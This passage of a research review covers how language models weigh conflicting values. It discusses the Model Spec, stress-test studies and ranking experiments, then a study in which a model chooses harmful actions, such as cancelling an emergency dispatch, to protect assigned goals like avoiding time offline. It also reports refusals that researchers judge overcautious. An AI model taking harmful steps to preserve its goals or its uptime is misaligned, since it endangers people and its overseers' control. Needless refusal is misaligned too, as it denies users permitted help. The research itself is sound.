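Asking the questions in sequence can avoid this. A judge could first decide whether a reply to the chest-pain question is accurate, then decide how much reassurance adds or subtracts, given the first judgment. Adding the two judgments gives each of the four replies its true value.

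*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) provides some evidence that narrower questions help with a contested judgment. A GPT model labeled TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. When it gave one overall label, it tended to flag any negative comment that mentioned immigration. The researchers then split the judgment into two questions, and comments that only criticized policy or expressed economic worries got a "no" to the first. The model's average agreement with human labels across topics rose from 74% to 79%, and the share of comments about welfare that it flagged fell from 62% to 34%.

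In that task, the researchers could decide in advance how to combine the answers. Legal rules sometimes allow this too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants reviewed court cases by marking whether each requirement was satisfied, and the researchers combined the marks. An annotator judging a reply to a worried patient has no such list of requirements.

Sequential questions also help the judge more than they help the reward model. The judge answers one question per consideration, but the reward model still has to predict the answers for combinations of considerations it has never seen.

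## Observations of trained models facing value conflicts

Researchers can also give a finished model requests in which values conflict and record the tradeoffs it makes. But a finished model has learned from web text, example answers, comparisons, written principles and problems with checkable answers, so a bad tradeoff could come from any of them. To tell whether pairwise comparisons caused it, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without them and test every copy on the same requests. The studies described here instead tested models as their developers had released them.

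### Priorities that developers write down

Some developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care in their work. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

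The Spec fixes in advance whose instructions take priority. Earlier editions had five levels, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*: root rules that nobody can override, OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and default guidelines that context can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one and found that this order and the "red-line" principles protecting human safety and rights were fundamentally unchanged.

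This chain of command ranks instructions, but it doesn't rank the considerations that go into an answer. If a developer forbids medical advice and a user asks for it, the model should follow the developer. But if a patient asks about chest pain and nobody has given other instructions, the chain of command doesn't determine how much reassurance to add to a true answer. The duty to be truthful rules out "It's nothing", much as a gate in a rubric would, and the model has to judge the rest.

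OpenAI limits that judgment. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what a person "really" wants risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also describes new guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to infer what people intend.

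Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are "overdetermined", meaning that several reasons support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Preference data have the same weakness when every consideration favors the same answer, because the choice then gives no evidence of how the values are weighted against each other.

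Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. An approach based on character probably leaves the model to do more of the weighing between values, since being honest and kind doesn't by itself determine when honesty should outweigh kindness.

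Both documents state a developer's aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### Conflicts that the written principles don't settle

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for conflicts that an earlier edition of the Spec, from April 2025, failed to settle. Their method had four steps:

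1. They took 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. Language models wrote a user request for each pair that made it hard to satisfy both values, then rewrote it to favor one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, of which the researchers kept about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.
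3. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), and matched each model's answer to a point on that range.

One user who is about to address a company's board asks for a punchy paragraph, without caveats, promising that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Following the instruction conflicts with giving advice that is good for the business.

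The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high. If half the models scored 2 and half scored 5, the standard deviation would be 1.5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

To relate disagreement to the Spec, the researchers had three language models judge whether answers from OpenAI's five models complied with it. They flagged any answer that at least two judges found non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table covers 1,000 requests.

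| Result for OpenAI's five models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The study's main finding is that violations were 5 to 13 times as common where models disagreed, counting only requests for which the judges flagged all five answers. The rate rose from 1.1% to 5.1% in the table, and from 0.7% to 9.7% between requests with low and high disagreement. Requests with at least one flagged answer were only 3.4 times as common where models disagreed.

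The researchers focused on unanimous failures because these failures may point to a fault in the Spec. If five models answer very differently and the rules are clear, at least one answer should comply. In some cases the researchers found a contradiction. When a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses, supplying it broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions". In other cases, a principle was too vague. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that neither had kept to "an objective point of view", but it is unclear what an objective answer would be.

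Another possible explanation for the pattern is that requests that divide models are harder or more sensitive, and that models break even clear rules more often when a request is hard. Outright contradictions also seem uncommon, since at least one of the five answers passed for about 90% of the requests with the most disagreement.

The evidence for gaps is stronger. For 17.9% of the requests that strongly divided OpenAI's models, judges rated all five answers compliant. In one such case, a user wanted to build weapons for self-defense. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Training on compliance alone would therefore not favor the more helpful refusals.

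The judges also interpreted the Spec differently. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, about as often as OpenAI's human annotators agreed with one another in 2022, though on a different task. One disputed answer was a homeschooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in it and judged it compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science broke the rule on accuracy. Developers use language models like these to produce training feedback, so the policy learns a written principle as its annotators interpret it. Buyl and colleagues found the same with human annotators.

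Neither agreement nor disagreement among models establishes which response is right. In one disagreement, a grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, and three Claude models declined because it might blur boundaries during grief. The researchers consider such refusals overcautious, but other people might not. In another case, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers count this as a violation because the Spec told models to present any point on the spectrum of opinion, but one could equally conclude that the models were right and the principle was too broad.

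Models from the same developer tended to favor similar values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. The researchers note that these patterns could come from pretraining data, alignment data or the written principles. The values that reward models inherit from their base models could also contribute.

### Priorities that change with the situation

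*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the values ten models endorse in the abstract with those they favor in a concrete conflict. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers measured the former with a standard psychological questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Each of its 40 items describes a person, such as one who thinks everyone in the world should have equal opportunities.

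For the concrete part, the researchers wrote 36 scenarios that set opposing values against each other. In one, a country plans a river project that would make it dominant in the region but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o filled in the details and rated, from 1 to 6, how far each answer acted on a value. The researchers subtracted each model's average score, so the results show a value's priority relative to the others. The table shows how these priorities shifted from the questionnaire to the scenarios for the six values they discuss most.

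| Value | Average shift | Models that shifted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition (respect for a culture's or religion's customs) | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power (status and control) | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
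| Conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms) | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The researchers describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatic priorities. A simpler explanation could account for part of the change: the models give each value a fixed weight, so a value does better in conflicts when the opposing values have low weights. It can't account for all of it, because benevolence and universalism were both set against power and achievement, yet moved in opposite directions. So did tradition and conformity, which were both set against self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. However, each value appeared in only six to nine scenarios, so a few that made tradition look sympathetic could account for much of its rise.

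Priorities shifted again when the researchers told the models that delay would cause systemic failure and that they had to choose one side immediately. Security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, and conformity rose by 0.33. Tradition fell by 0.54 and hedonism by 0.47. The warning was the same whichever side a model chose. If it had added the same amount to both options, it couldn't have changed which one a model chose, so the shift looks like an interaction between the situation and the values. It could also have a simpler cause, since a threat of systemic failure is itself a reason to pick the safer option.

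Roles had larger effects. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model favored the value most when asked to argue for it, less when asked neutrally, and least when asked to argue for the opposing side. The average difference between arguing for a value and arguing for the opposing side was 2.46 points. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as their supreme principle, that value always ranked first. This was true even of power, which had ranked ninth for one model and last for the other.

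This flexibility had some limits. When invited to criticize particular values, the models readily did so for power, tradition and four others, but all ten models remained neutral or positive about self-direction and universalism.

These results make it unlikely that a single list of fixed priorities describes the models' behavior. They don't show whether the models' priorities change at the right times, because the study didn't compare the changes with how people think priorities should change. Many people, for example, would want security to count for more in an emergency.

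### Asking models to rank their values

The format of a question also affects how consistent a model appears. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, that earlier researchers had drawn from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. For stated preferences, they asked models which of two values mattered more. For revealed preferences, they had models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas and ranked the values by how often the chosen actions favored them. They then measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order).

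They tried three formats:

- **Forced choice in both parts.** The match varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was about 0.2.
- **"Equal preference" and "depends" allowed for stated preferences only.** The match improved for most models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it rose to about 0.7.
- **The same options allowed in both parts.** For many models the match fell to around zero or below.

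The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the second format, this removed abstract comparisons where a model showed no clear preference, and the remaining ones predicted its choices better. In the third format, some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. The 16 values form 120 pairs, so a model that was neutral on 90% of them would leave only 12 comparisons, and ranking 16 values takes at least 15.

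If values interact, "depends" may be the most accurate answer to which of two values matters more. Suppose a model puts honesty before tact whenever someone's health is at stake, and tact first otherwise. It has no general ranking of the two. Honesty will rank higher in its choices if 60% of the dilemmas concern health, and tact will if 40% do. A mismatch with its stated ranking would then reflect the mix of dilemmas, not inconsistency. But a model might also answer "depends" to avoid a difficult question, and the rankings don't show which reason applies.

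Giving a model a ranking of values to follow doesn't reliably change what it does. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and gave it the same dilemmas again. A few small models then matched their rankings better, but many did worse, including all the Claude models. Earlier work they cite found that such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. Longer lists may be harder to follow, but a fixed order is also the wrong instruction if the right priority depends on the case.

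### Predicting a choice from its parts

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) is the closest test for interactions. It studied one open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in conflicts where the model could achieve a goal only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths. The 18 harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm produced 252 conflicts.

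They first scored goals and harms separately, by asking the model which of two goals would be worse to fail at and which of two harms would be worse to commit. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the answers into an importance score for each goal and a severity score for each harm. These scores reproduced the direction of 99% of the comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms.

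They then presented the 252 conflicts and read the model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers. To predict that preference, they used an additive formula:

log odds of choosing the harm = constant + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

They fitted b, c and the constant to some of the conflicts and tested the formula on the rest. The table shows how much of the variation in the held-out conflicts each version of the formula explained.

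| What the formula includes | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal only | 23.4% |
| Severity of the harm only | 30.2% |
| Both, added together | 55.8% |
| Both, plus importance × severity | 59.2% |
| A separate effect for each goal and harm, added together | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an interaction | 88.8% |

The additive formula did almost as well when the researchers withheld every conflict involving a particular goal (explaining 54.4%) or a particular harm (55.7%). This is a success at predicting new combinations, because the comparisons used to compute the scores never paired a goal with a harm. Jaipersaud and Creager conclude that addition is by far the largest component of the model's decisions.

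The versions with separate effects learn those effects directly from the conflicts, which lets a sum fit as well as it can. Adding an interaction to them still explained about two-fifths of the variation that the sum had missed. This interaction could only multiply one number for each goal by one number for each harm, so less regular interactions could explain some of the rest.

A high percentage of explained variation doesn't show that the remaining interactions are harmless. In the chest-pain example, the best additive model explains 90% of the variation in the true values of the four replies but doesn't distinguish the false comfort from the empty reply.

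The results also come from a format in which the model answers with one letter. The researchers rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios. The model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence, and 74% of the time when it had to select a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, where it had to find the relevant facts itself, the rate was 3%. But in 84% of the mailbox runs it neither took nor refused the harmful action, so the low rate is weak evidence of good priorities.

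The conflicts were also unlikely to reveal interactions between values, because each set a single goal against a single harm, and the two usually had little to do with each other. For example, going offline for ten minutes is about equally bad whether the alternative is leaking a document or impersonating a colleague. Accuracy and reassurance are much more closely connected in the reply to the patient.
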